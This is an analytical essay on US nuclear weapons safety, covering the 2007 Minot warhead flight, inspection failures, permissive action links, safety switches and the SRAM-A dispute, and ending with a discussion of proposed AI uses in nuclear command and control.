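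The Pentagon's 2024 surety instruction directs officials to review handling practices, as necessary, after a "nuclear weapon incident", which it defines as an intentional act involving suspected adversaries, criminals or terrorists. Read literally, this definition would not cover a repeat of the best-known recent lapse, a 2007 flight on which nobody meant to move nuclear warheads. The Black Vault's *Bent Spear*, a page of released government files, puts that flight in the middle category. Officials could still order a review after such a lapse, and other reporting rules may be broader.

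### The flight from Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles, six under each wing. The Air Force was supposed to remove the missiles' nuclear warheads before the flight, but six missiles still had theirs.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different set of six missiles because some of its parts would expire sooner. They changed the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day. The crews therefore collected one of the original sets, which nobody had prepared for the trip.

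A missile with a nuclear warhead looks the same from outside as one with a dummy, so the rules required four groups to check:

1. The crew that opened the storage building had to verify what was in every missile before anyone did anything else.
2. The convoy crew had to check the missiles before towing them away.
3. The aircraft's crew chief had to check them before accepting them.
4. The aircrew had to check each missile under both wings before taking off.

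The first crew did not check properly, and the other three did not follow the procedure either. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but the convoy crew started connecting the trailer during the check to save time. A convoy crew at Barksdale found the error only after the flight, when it made the required check. By then the warheads had been out of storage for about 36 hours, and nobody at Minot had noticed they were gone.

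If each group independently missed a live warhead once in 100 times, all four would miss it once in 100 million times. But the groups were not independent. They all believed the missiles were unarmed, so they had the same reason not to look, and their checks failed together, as several switches can in a single fire.

No weapon detonated and nobody tried to launch one, so the flight was a near miss rather than a safety failure. It still supports the argument, because safeguards had weakened without the people in charge knowing.

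### Why the inspectors had not noticed

The shortcuts at Minot were not new. Crews had once signed a form and checked serial numbers every time a weapon changed hands, but the bomber force had dropped this practice. A single sheet of paper had replaced the signs on several sides of each set of unarmed missiles and the orange cones around it.

Surety inspectors regularly examined the steps that failed, from removing weapons from storage to the aircrew's acceptance of them. Yet the Defense Science Board found no inspection report that identified the shortcuts. Minot's bomb wing was still certified for nuclear work on the day of the flight, 14 months after its last joint inspection with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It had been allowed to keep operating after that inspection, whatever grade it received.

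One reason is that the rules had loosened along with the practice. Inspectors compare what crews do with what the rules require, and that comparison cannot show that the rules themselves have become too weak. In the early 1990s, the Air Force replaced its detailed regulations with instructions that explained what to do but often not how. The Defense Science Board later could not find a written directive specifying how to mark unarmed missiles, and some crew members did not think that "verify" meant physically looking.

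Inspectors also see only a small sample. Bomber inspections required one loading operation for each type of weapon assigned to the unit. Suppose a crew skips a step in one loading out of ten, even while inspectors are watching. Inspectors who watch three loadings would have only a 27 percent chance of seeing the crew skip it. If the crew skips the step only when nobody is watching, inspectors would never see the problem.

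The inspectors varied in quality. The Air Force had no formal qualifications for inspectors and no training course of its own for them. In the eight months after the flight, when they should have been most alert, service inspectors rated 20 of 21 inspections satisfactory. Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who took part in these inspections, thought five of the units should have failed. Only the service team's grade counted, and senior Pentagon leaders did not review the agency's reports.

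The Defense Science Board recommended that the agency grade the inspectors instead of running its own parallel inspections of units. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction makes the agency responsible for overseeing surety inspections but does not describe how well that oversight works.

A surety grade therefore records whether people followed the written procedures while inspectors watched. This is useful, because the crews at Minot would have found the warheads if they had followed the procedures. But the grade is only a proxy for the chance of unauthorized use. Nobody can check whether units with better grades have fewer unauthorized launches, because no unit has had one.

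### Reviews and dismissals in 2008

The Defense Science Board blamed careless crews, but also a sharp decline in attention to nuclear weapons since 1990. In that year a four-star general ran Strategic Air Command, while by 2007 the most senior officer on the Air Force staff whose daily work was mainly nuclear was a colonel. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. The training course for new B-52 crews included no nuclear flights. One experienced aircraft commander told the reviewers that the nuclear mission was "all about procedures", while the conventional one was about results.

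This evidence only partly fits the idea that readiness displaces safety. The bombers' nuclear readiness had declined along with their nuclear safety, as conventional bombing took priority over both. The missile force had no more unauthorized launches to learn from than the bomber force, but only the missile force still required signatures when warheads changed hands. A shortage of accidents alone cannot explain that difference. The missile force had only a nuclear mission, and officials said it kept the signatures because its warheads routinely left the base for the silos.

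A lapse in safety had prompted the reviews, but many of the proposed remedies concerned readiness. The Defense Science Board wanted to return to readiness inspections every 18 months, with surety inspectors watching the same exercises under realistic time pressure. Larry Welch, who led these reviews, told senators that the inspections had become so limited that "they don't really demonstrate operational readiness", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Watching crews under pressure would probably also test their safety habits better.

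World Politics Review's *Global Insights* recounts that Defense Secretary Robert Gates set up another task force in June 2008, after the Minot flight and a second embarrassment involving nuclear weapon components. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, led it. Gates asked the group to examine the control of nuclear weapons and to strengthen international understanding of the American deterrent's credibility. Its first report, in September 2008, covered the Air Force, and its second covered the whole Defense Department.

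The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticizes the group for putting too much effort into the second task and promoting nuclear weapons instead of fixing the problems behind the flight. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the military had neglected its nuclear mission, because people who wanted more support for that mission had already made it before the flight. The criticism does not cast doubt on the skipped checks or the missing signatures, which anyone would count as failures whatever their view of deterrence.

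The Air Force relieved four commanders after the flight, and in June 2008 Gates forced out its civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley. He cited a decline in nuclear standards and poor oversight by the service's leaders. Both men had also clashed with Gates over how many F-22 fighters to buy, so the nuclear lapses may not have been the only reason.

### From too lax to too many

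Minot's bomb wing lost its nuclear certification for about seven months. In May 2008, soon after regaining it, the wing fell short in another inspection. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported weaknesses in security and "logistics movement". Logistics movement covers the kind of work that had gone wrong the previous August.

The Air Force then made its inspections stricter, and more units failed, among them F.E. Warren and two units at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. A general responsible for the Kirtland units said "anything less than full compliance is not acceptable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Units that would have passed in 2007 may have failed in 2009 only because the standard had changed, so pass rates are a poor guide to whether safety was getting better or worse.

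The missile wing at Malmstrom failed its August 2013 inspection because of errors in one of several exercises, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Wing Falls Short in Inspection*. The Associated Press later obtained an internal review showing that guards had been too slow to retake a silo in a mock takeover. This drill tested a safeguard against unauthorized use much more directly than a paperwork check does. But the inspection has only two grades, so a wing with one bad drill gets the same result as one with failures throughout. The inspection also missed the exam cheating.

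Lieutenant General Jim Kowalski, who led Air Force Global Strike Command, said that a failed inspection did not mean the arsenal's safety was at risk. If he was right, passing an inspection is also weak evidence that the arsenal is safe.

Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* describes a review, about three and a half years after the Minot flight, that recommended inspecting bomber and missile units less often. In 2014, after the cheating scandal, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel released the results of two larger reviews, an internal one and the one by Welch and Harvey. He said they had found a culture of micromanagement and excessive inspection, along with shortages of people and equipment. Officials told reporters that the three missile bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads and sending it to each other by FedEx.

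The shared tools were a readiness problem, and years of inspections had not got the bases enough sets.

Inspectors can learn more from the same number of inspections by arriving unannounced. Units then cannot spend weeks preparing, so inspectors see something closer to ordinary work. After these reviews, the U.S. Navy (2015) issued rules that provided for inspections with little or no notice.

### Does attention fade between scandals?

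Advisers had warned about the bomber force long before the Minot flight. A committee reported in 1995 that bomber crews were still highly competent, but that their nuclear experience would not last unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it. More warnings followed in 1998 and 2006. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Pentagon had received credible reports of decline for at least a decade and had done little that was effective or lasting. Leaders therefore knew that attention was fading, but not that crews had stopped checking missiles.

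Events since then look like a cycle, with stricter inspections after 2007, a call for fewer inspections a few years later, and another scandal in 2014. But big reviews usually follow scandals, so there is less evidence about the years between them, when safeguards might have been just as weak. Cutting inspections is also poor evidence of fading attention when reviewers recommend it because the inspections are doing harm.

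A better test would follow the failure rate over many years, with the same independent team applying the same standard. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon began classifying inspection grades in 2017, so outsiders can no longer attempt this. The public thereby lost its only regular, if imperfect, measure of nuclear safety.

Little is public about more recent inspections. In 2023, the Air Force began allowing inspectors to do some parts of nuclear inspections remotely (Department of the Air Force 2023). This may reduce the burden on units, but remote inspectors could miss things they would see in person. The Pentagon's December 2024 instruction requires the services to certify software as well as people and equipment before nuclear operations.

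No change to surety inspections in 2025 or 2026 is publicly documented. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) concerns what would happen after a nuclear attack. Everything except its title is secret, so secrecy hides evidence about readiness as well as safety.

### The failsafe review

Inspectors mostly check whether people follow the rules, while a "failsafe" review examines whether the rules and equipment are good enough to prevent accidental, unauthorized or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led one for the United States in the early 1990s. It led to more than 50 safety measures, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024).

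No similar review took place for the next three decades, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* points out. The group, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, pressed for a new one, and Congress ordered it in the defense act for fiscal 2022. The act called for an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, so the review covered readiness as well as safety. The Pentagon said it would include weapons, command and control, and attack warning systems.

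The review ended in 2024, and Congress received a briefing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. The review's findings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found weakened safeguards, what they recommended or whether the Pentagon has acted.

Two such reviews in about 32 years is a slow pace for finding weak rules, given that the Air Force rehearses missile launches twice a year. Andreasen wants the president to make failsafe reviews regular. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state. It warned that AI could undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

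## Disputes over locks and safety devices on American weapons

If military organizations overlook safety failures, we would expect them to be slow to adopt safety devices. Since the late 1950s, engineers have proposed many devices to prevent accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosions, and the American armed services have often resisted them or installed them slowly. Officials may not have seen the danger, since no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. But the services may have been protecting their autonomy, or leaders may have understood the danger and decided that weapons that failed in war would be worse.

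| Explanation | What officials knew | Devices they would resist most | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden danger | Very little | Any that cost money or time | An accident or new analysis |
| Service autonomy | Possibly a lot | Those that give outsiders control | An order from civilian leaders |
| Deliberate choice | A lot | Those that could delay or block a launch | A weaker enemy or a more reliable device |

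The argument that military organizations notice readiness failures but overlook safety failures depends mainly on the danger being hidden from them. If officials had read detailed warnings and still did nothing, the lack of accidents might explain why they felt no urgency, but they could not say they were unaware of the danger.

### A study with no detonations to count

RAND, then an Air Force think tank, produced an early and influential study of the problem, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958). Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from detonating until it had gone through the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile.

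Fred Iklé could not estimate a rate of accidental detonations because none had occurred. According to Schlosser, he warned that this clean record gave little confidence about the future. He had to reason from how weapons worked and what the people around them could do, though some dangers were obvious. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé later recalled that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon.

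This kind of reasoning can show how a disaster could happen, but not how often it will. An official could accept everything Iklé wrote and still think a lock was not worth adding. But the Air Force's own think tank had produced the study, so the services were not simply refusing to examine the risk.

### Coded locks for weapons in Europe

The permissive action link grew out of safety work at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical parts of American nuclear weapons. Engineers there were adding sensors like those Iklé wanted. According to the National Security Archive, the engineers called the sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

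These sensors were no use in a demolition charge, which soldiers put in place and which has no flight to detect. Stevens recounts that Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed only when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In December 1960, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory traveled with members of a congressional committee who were worried about the custody of American weapons in Europe. When he returned, he saw that the switch could also serve as a lock, leaving a gap in the arming circuit that only someone with the right code could close.

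Troops had to unlock the first model of lock on the ground before they could send the weapon to its target. Later designs were harder to bypass. Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing a lock should be about as difficult as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

On June 6, 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), also called for extra money, $23 million by Stevens's account. Officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", in words quoted by the National Security Archive, though neither had happened. The change came from outside review by members of Congress, a new invention and a civilian order.

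Many officers disliked the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons. Some of the officials who studied it in 1961 thought guards were enough, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness" (quoted in Schlosser). The services also insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link", Sandia's term, to "permissive action link", because "permissive" sounded less like a restriction.

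After the locks went into service, their batteries and chargers began to fail. Stevens describes extreme resentment among military personnel, some of whom thought civilians had endangered their missions by forcing unreliable hardware on them.

Hidden danger doesn't explain these disputes well, because both sides could say what the locks were for. A desire for autonomy and a deliberate choice to favor readiness both fit, but they are hard to separate. A lock that lets a distant civilian withhold permission can also stop a loyal crew from firing, so an officer could object to it for either reason.

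### The zeros in the Minuteman control centres

Kennedy's order did not cover Strategic Air Command's missiles and bombers in the United States. In August 1963, officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put locks on the Minuteman, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

The underground control centres had a panel with eight numbered dials for unlocking the Minuteman missiles. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004), a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command had left the dials at zero, so every crew knew the combination. Robert McNamara, who was defense secretary when the missiles entered service, had believed that the locks worked and was outraged when Blair told him otherwise.

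The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon about the claim. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. A page dated June 1973 gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the dials. The launch checklist has a step for turning a switch beside the dials, but none for entering a code. The March 1978 manual shows a different panel and includes a step for entering a code. The difference reflects a plan, described in Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, to remove the "launch enable code" from the control centres and send crews an unlock code as part of the launch order.

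These documents are strong evidence that before 1977, a crew could unlock its missiles without receiving a code from outside. The Air Force's denial might still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment, so the panel may have stored a separate code while the dials rested at zero. But a code stored in the control centre would not stop the crew inside it, so the safeguard against the crew was still the rule that two officers had to act together.

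Strategic Air Command had a reason to set the codes to zeros. If an attack destroyed the headquarters that held secret codes, hundreds of missiles could survive in their silos but be useless. *The secret code is 00000000*, a 2004 post to a mailing list, calls the zeros unsurprising for this reason and adds that designers meant the locks to stop people from capturing weapons, not to restrain launch officers.

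The command also knew that its missiles could malfunction. Blair quotes a 1962 checklist for responding to an alarm that meant about half the conditions for launch had been met and one more error or fault could start a countdown. Crews could delay an accidental launch for about two hours and 40 minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, Blair writes, a security team could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

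Deliberate choice therefore explains the Minuteman case well, but the military seems to have made the choice. If McNamara was right about what he knew, the civilian in charge never got to weigh the risks. That also makes it a case of service autonomy.

The change came from an effort to save money. Under a programme called Rivet Save, Strategic Air Command wanted fewer missile crews, so each would be on duty more often. It decided to let one officer sleep during a shift, although Blair says crews had long been doing so against the rules. With one officer asleep, the other would be unsupervised, so the command needed a lock that worked. Another possible cause, mentioned in the mailing-list post, is an article Blair published in 1977 about the danger that someone might capture a silo. The command's own history is better evidence of its motives, and the passage Blair quotes from it is about sleeping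 crews.

The command avoided depending on an outside code for about 15 years, then accepted one when doing so helped with staffing. Communications may have improved enough by then to make the risk tolerable, or the risk may never have been as serious as the command assumed. Today, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes that crews need, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*.

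### How a weapon survives a fire

Locks prevent people from using a weapon without authorization. Other devices prevent it from detonating accidentally in a fire, lightning strike or crash, and they need no secret code from headquarters.

A modern weapon explodes when its detonators receive a pulse of high voltage. In many early bombs, a switch driven by a small electric motor kept the batteries disconnected from the firing parts. The motor ran on ordinary 28-volt current, the kind aircraft wiring carries, so a short circuit in the wrong place could arm the bomb.

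The newer system has several parts that work together:

1. Designers put the firing parts inside an "exclusion region", surrounded by a barrier that keeps out stray electricity.
2. The arming and firing power can enter only through stronglinks, the switches described earlier. Typically, one stronglink closes when it receives a signal that the crew intends to use the weapon, and the other when the weapon has gone through the motions of a real attack.
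3. A weaklink, such as a capacitor, sits inside the barrier, where heat ruins it and so disables the weapon before the stronglinks fail.

The signals work because accidents are unlikely to produce them by chance. Suppose a signal has 20 pulses, each one of two kinds. If a damaged circuit produced 20 pulses at random, the chance of a match would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A steady current from a broken power line would not match at all. The pattern does not have to be secret, because it is meant to protect against accidents such as lightning strikes, not against people who might learn it.

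Sandia kept these switches separate from the coded locks because the two should ideally operate at different times. As Stevens explains, the safety switches should close as late as possible, after the crew has committed the weapon to its target. The lock should open as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the force is ready.

Sandia Lab News (2013) describes stronglinks as meant to improve safety without compromising reliability. A stronglink can fail, as any added part can, but unlike a lock it cannot leave a force waiting for a missing code. If fear of a failed deterrent were the main reason the services resisted safety devices, they should have accepted stronglinks much more easily than locks.

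### Bob Peurifoy and the older bombs

In September 1973, Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development. By the end of the year, he had reviewed the stockpile in light of the laboratory's earlier fire tests and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk.

Peurifoy first had to persuade his own managers. At a briefing on February 1, 1974, according to Stevens, the response ranged from indifference to opposition. Two vice presidents argued that modifying old bombs would suggest Sandia had made mistakes. They also thought that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research.

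On November 15, 1974, Glenn Fowler, the vice president above Peurifoy, put the warning in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. He recommended retiring or modifying seven types of weapon between 1975 and 1985 and replacing four others. Until then, he wrote, aircraft on alert should carry such weapons only on missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". He also asked the commission to make sure the defense secretary knew about the risks.

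Sandia backed the letter with an exhibit of burned and crushed weapon parts. Donald Cotter, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the weapons programme, reacted angrily, although he had worked on safety engineering himself. At Sandia he had proposed a switch to sense whether a weapon was on its way to a target, and had helped to develop the permissive action link.

Stevens describes most of the official response as delay disguised as a demand for detailed studies, though he considers the technical work in the resulting study, done in 1975 and 1976, remarkably good. The Pentagon soon required a less sensitive explosive in the one new bomb then in development. Officials were willing to make new weapons safer but reluctant to pay for changes to old ones that might soon be retired. This is a common way to save money and not necessarily careless, but some old weapons stayed in service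 much longer than expected.

By 1990, Sandia had shown its evidence to about 5,000 people, including senior officers and civilian officials, so after 1974 the danger was no longer hidden from the people who could have acted on it.

### A safety switch with a bypass

In late 1977, the B61-5 became the first bomb with most of the new safety features to reach production. The Air Force wanted to carry it on the F-4, an old fighter-bomber that could not send the required signal in flight, so the designers had to add an external switch that bypassed one of the bomb's two safety devices.

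The Air Force chose to bypass one of the two devices when loading the bomb, so the aircraft would stand on alert in Europe with only the other working. Sandia objected that December. In the previous four years, F-4s had suffered at least five electrical incidents that could have sent stray voltage into a bomb, and one incident had operated a bomb's safety component.

Leon Smith, a Sandia director, joined a review at an air base in West Germany. He concluded that crews could bypass the device at the last opportunity before takeoff and still meet the time limit. The reviewers still recommended approving the Air Force's rules. Sandia dropped the matter, partly because the F-4 was about to leave the nuclear mission.

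This is a better example than the Minuteman locks of readiness taking priority by default. If Smith was right, the Air Force went without a safety device during months of alert duty and gained nothing it needed. Officials had the record of electrical faults, so they did not lack data. They may have cared more about keeping the loading procedure simple, or they may not have wanted to give in to the laboratory.

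### The missile on the alert bombers

Peurifoy worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert. Its warhead lacked the modern electrical system, and a fuel fire could engulf a loaded aircraft on the ground.

In September 1980, as Schlosser recounts, an engine caught fire on a B-52 standing alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, with SRAM-A missiles aboard. The wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The accident was not enough to change policy, and the SRAM-A stayed on alert for almost ten more years. The Air Force planned to replace it with a newer missile, but budget and technical problems slowed the work.

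In February 1988, Peurifoy wrote to the Energy Department asking for a meeting with the senior council on nuclear weapons, and got no reply. That July, a panel led by Gordon Moe, an outside consultant, reported that "attention to safety has waned" and that the chance of an accident would stay unacceptably high until officials acted. Officials still did not take the missile off alert.

In April 1989, Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia while campaigning for a colleague. He heard Peurifoy's briefing, asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and offered to raise it himself. After that, Moe was able to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney.

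The Pentagon and the Energy Department then disagreed over how to study the missile. Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official, insisted on numerical estimates of the risk. The Energy Department had long held that nobody could predict how the old hardware would behave in a fire, so any number would be misleading. In July 1990, the numerical study also found the missile's safety inadequate.

*Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that Energy Department officials told senators on May 23, 1990, that all American weapons were safe, but that testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this assurance. Two days later, the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the SRAM-A on alert. In June, Cheney ordered crews to take the missiles off the alert bombers temporarily, and in December he made the peacetime ban permanent.

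Congress had also appointed three physicists to review the whole stockpile. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) described the danger as an accident that could scatter plutonium or even produce a nuclear explosion. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that most weapons in the stockpile would need changes to meet modern safety criteria unless they were retired. Some weapons lacked even the data for a credible safety analysis. The panel wanted every weapon to have the modern electrical system.

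The clean safety record still influenced the debate. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, which a congressional committee chairman had requested that July, called the nuclear safety record "perfect". This was correct, but the record could not establish whether an old warhead would survive a fuel fire.

Ignorance of the danger can explain inaction on the SRAM-A only until the early 1970s, when the tests revealed the problem. After that, officials made a decision only once outside reviewers, Congress and the press got involved. The long delay is consistent with the idea that officials neglect risks that don't show up in measured results, but embarrassment and reluctance to spend money on old weapons could also explain it.

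The timing may have been deliberate. The Soviet threat was fading in 1990, so taking missiles off alert carried less risk than it would have in 1980. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert. Much of the stockpile's modernization then came from retiring older weapons. By 1995, the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that the weapons due to remain under the START II treaty were fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion. The group campaigns for disarmament, so it had little reason to overstate the weapons' safety.

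Stevens worked closely with Peurifoy, and his history tells one side of the story. He concedes that others could interpret the SRAM-A dispute differently. Many of the services' records are still secret, and they might show that the services weighed the risks more carefully than his account suggests.

### Engineers outside the chain of command

The laboratories belonged to a civilian agency, and their engineers did not need good readiness scores to be promoted. They could also find evidence of safety problems before a disaster happened. In 1962, crews unloading four bombs after alert duty overseas found the bombs' safety switches in the armed position. The Pentagon did not count this as an accident. Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months tracing the fault to a loose nut in the aircraft that had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line.

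Civilian reviewers could also press a service to do more than it wanted. According to the National Security Archive, a review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with its launch circuits and fire it. The Navy proposed a remedy, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission thought it was not enough. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official behind the numerical safety limits, agreed, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. New analysis, supported by a senior civilian, was enough to bring about these changes even though no missile had been launched without authority.

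In the 1980s, Stevens objected to the Army's plans for the Pershing II missile. Its computerized launch exercises ran the countdown to one second before takeoff, and he feared that someone could turn a practice launch into a real one. The exercises that gave the Army data on readiness might have made an unauthorized launch easier. John Wagner, an Army captain who had worked at Sandia, answered this concern with a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal.

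The laboratories had priorities that competed with safety. In the mid-1950s, an engineer told a Sandia vice president about a fault in a safety switch and learned that fixing it must not delay the bomb. The engineers fixed the switch and kept the bomb on schedule. The 1974 briefing showed that managers could also be reluctant to admit flaws in older designs. Sandia's representative on military safety study groups could usually advise but not vote.

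The engineers also could not make sure that anyone installed their improvements. When the B-52 broke up over Goldsboro in January 1961, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made that type of bomb safer in such an accident, and kits for the Air Force to install were in the supply pipeline. Afterwards, the military took the remaining bombs of that type out of service until they had been modified. Writing 40 years later, Stevens knew of no procedure, then or since, for checking that such safety improvements reached the weapons on time.

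## What the military asks nuclear AI systems to do

Sandia's engineers often had to add safety devices to weapons that were already in service. With AI, officials can still set the safety requirements first, because most of its nuclear uses are at an early stage. So far, public documents mostly describe what AI should improve, such as speed or efficiency, and they state the limits as general principles.

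In June 2026, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that some nuclear work was continuing, for example on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

### Uses in service and uses on paper

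The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) is one of the fullest public accounts. It summarizes an unclassified meeting in February 2025 of 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funding bodies. According to this summary, AI is already part of American early warning and signals processing. Some of it is "classic" AI, which follows rules that programmers wrote, for example to combine data from several command centres. The military is probably also exploring machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. It was unclear whether the military is considering the kind of AI behind chatbots.

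In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) writes that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. The two accounts disagree partly because Lin is mainly concerned with machine learning. If hand-written rules count as AI, so does much ordinary software, perhaps including the warning computers that failed in 1979 and 1980.

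| Use | Status | Stated aim | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Adopted by the Air Force in 2023, nuclear use unconfirmed | Replace parts just before they fail | None specific to this use |
| Network defence | Under way, so presumably funded | Make communications and warning networks more secure | Must not make strategic forces easier to compromise |
| Early warning | Rule-based systems fielded | Analyse data faster and give leaders more time | A human "in the loop" |
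| Checking messages | Proposed | Verify identities and signals | Must not compromise the validation of orders |
| War planning | Proposed | Plan efficiently, raise the chance of success and reduce collateral damage | None specific to this use |
| Decision support | Proposed | Give commanders options and more time | A human "in the loop" |
| Screening and access | Proposed | Find unsuitable people and keep intruders out | People review the cases that AI flags |

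An office can time an analysis or count the parts it replaced before they failed, but none of the limits in the table includes a permitted error rate. However, several of the aims come from Lin or from people at the 2025 meeting, not from purchasing documents, and classified specifications may contain stricter limits.

Funding is harder to trace than use. At the 2025 meeting, participants with government experience said that much of the military's equipment was badly outdated, and that new companies had little hope of selling AI products for it without clear funding from Congress. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains two sections on nuclear forces that a House subcommittee proposed in May 2026, and neither mentions AI.

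Participants in the meeting saw NC3 modernization as a chance to decide where AI belongs before the designs are fixed. That chance may not last. Congress is trying to speed up nuclear modernization, according to *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the Federation of American Scientists' overview of the defense act signed in December 2025.

Maintenance is the least controversial use of AI. Participants agreed that it carried little risk and could improve nuclear surety, and Lin expects errors there to cause only minor inconvenience. Whether the risk is low depends on which faults the software looks for. A tool that predicted only the faults that would stop a launch could miss one like the loose nut that armed the safety switches of four bombs in 1962, and its record would still look excellent. No public evidence shows that the Air Force has defined faults this narrowly for its AI tools.

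### More time for the president

Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will give the president more time to decide. Suppose missiles will land in 25 minutes and officers need five of those minutes to assess the warning. Software that cut the assessment to two minutes would give the president three more minutes.

Extra time could help prevent a mistaken launch as well as a missed one. In November 1979, officials took almost six minutes to conclude that the attack shown on their screens was not real. When the military asks for speed, it is therefore not always putting readiness ahead of safety.

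After the false alarms of 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare a warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Software could save time by skipping that comparison. A contractor who had to meet a target set in minutes, with no matching limit on false alarms, would have a reason to leave such checks out.

Participants in the 2025 meeting suggested that AI could leave leaders with less time, because its analyses might encourage them to decide faster. The Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody has tested AI against other ways of gaining time. One such way might be to give up missiles in silos, which leaders may feel pressure to launch before an attack destroys them. Lin notes that a country without such missiles would not face that pressure, though he takes no position on whether to give them up.

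Lin argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the November 1979 test scenario as a real attack, because the scenario was designed to be realistic. But the false data did not reach every source, and officers with direct data from the sensors quickly noticed discrepancies. Software with the same direct connections might have detected them too, but software that received only NORAD's processed output could not have. Buyers should therefore specify independent data sources and require the system to report conflicts between them.

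### No agreed way to judge proposals

Participants in the 2025 meeting knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand AI in NC3. They also knew of no agreed American guidance for comparing AI with other changes that might achieve the same result.

This finding is weaker than it may sound, because the meeting was unclassified and the people who evaluate nuclear equipment may use methods they cannot discuss. The participants did not know of any government guidance, but the Federation of American Scientists states in its introduction that none exists. At least one relevant process did exist, since the Pentagon's surety instruction of December 2024 requires the services to certify software before nuclear operations. Certification can keep out a bad product, but it does not establish whether AI was a better choice than a simpler computer or a change in procedure.

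Congress has since included a general framework for assessing and overseeing military AI models in the fiscal 2026 defense act, according to the legal research group LawAI. It could help with NC3, but an error rate that is tolerable in logistics could be disastrous in a system that warns of nuclear attack.

Lin offers six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

1. Mistakes would have only minor consequences.
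2. Businesses are already developing something similar.
3. People have enough time to review the output.
4. Someone can compare the output with a clear right answer.
5. The rest of the system can keep working without the AI.
6. An independent mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions, because it is clear whether a part has failed and a mechanic can inspect the part before replacing it. Software that recommends how a president should respond to an attack meets very few of them, because there is little time for review and nobody can know whether another response would have turned out better.

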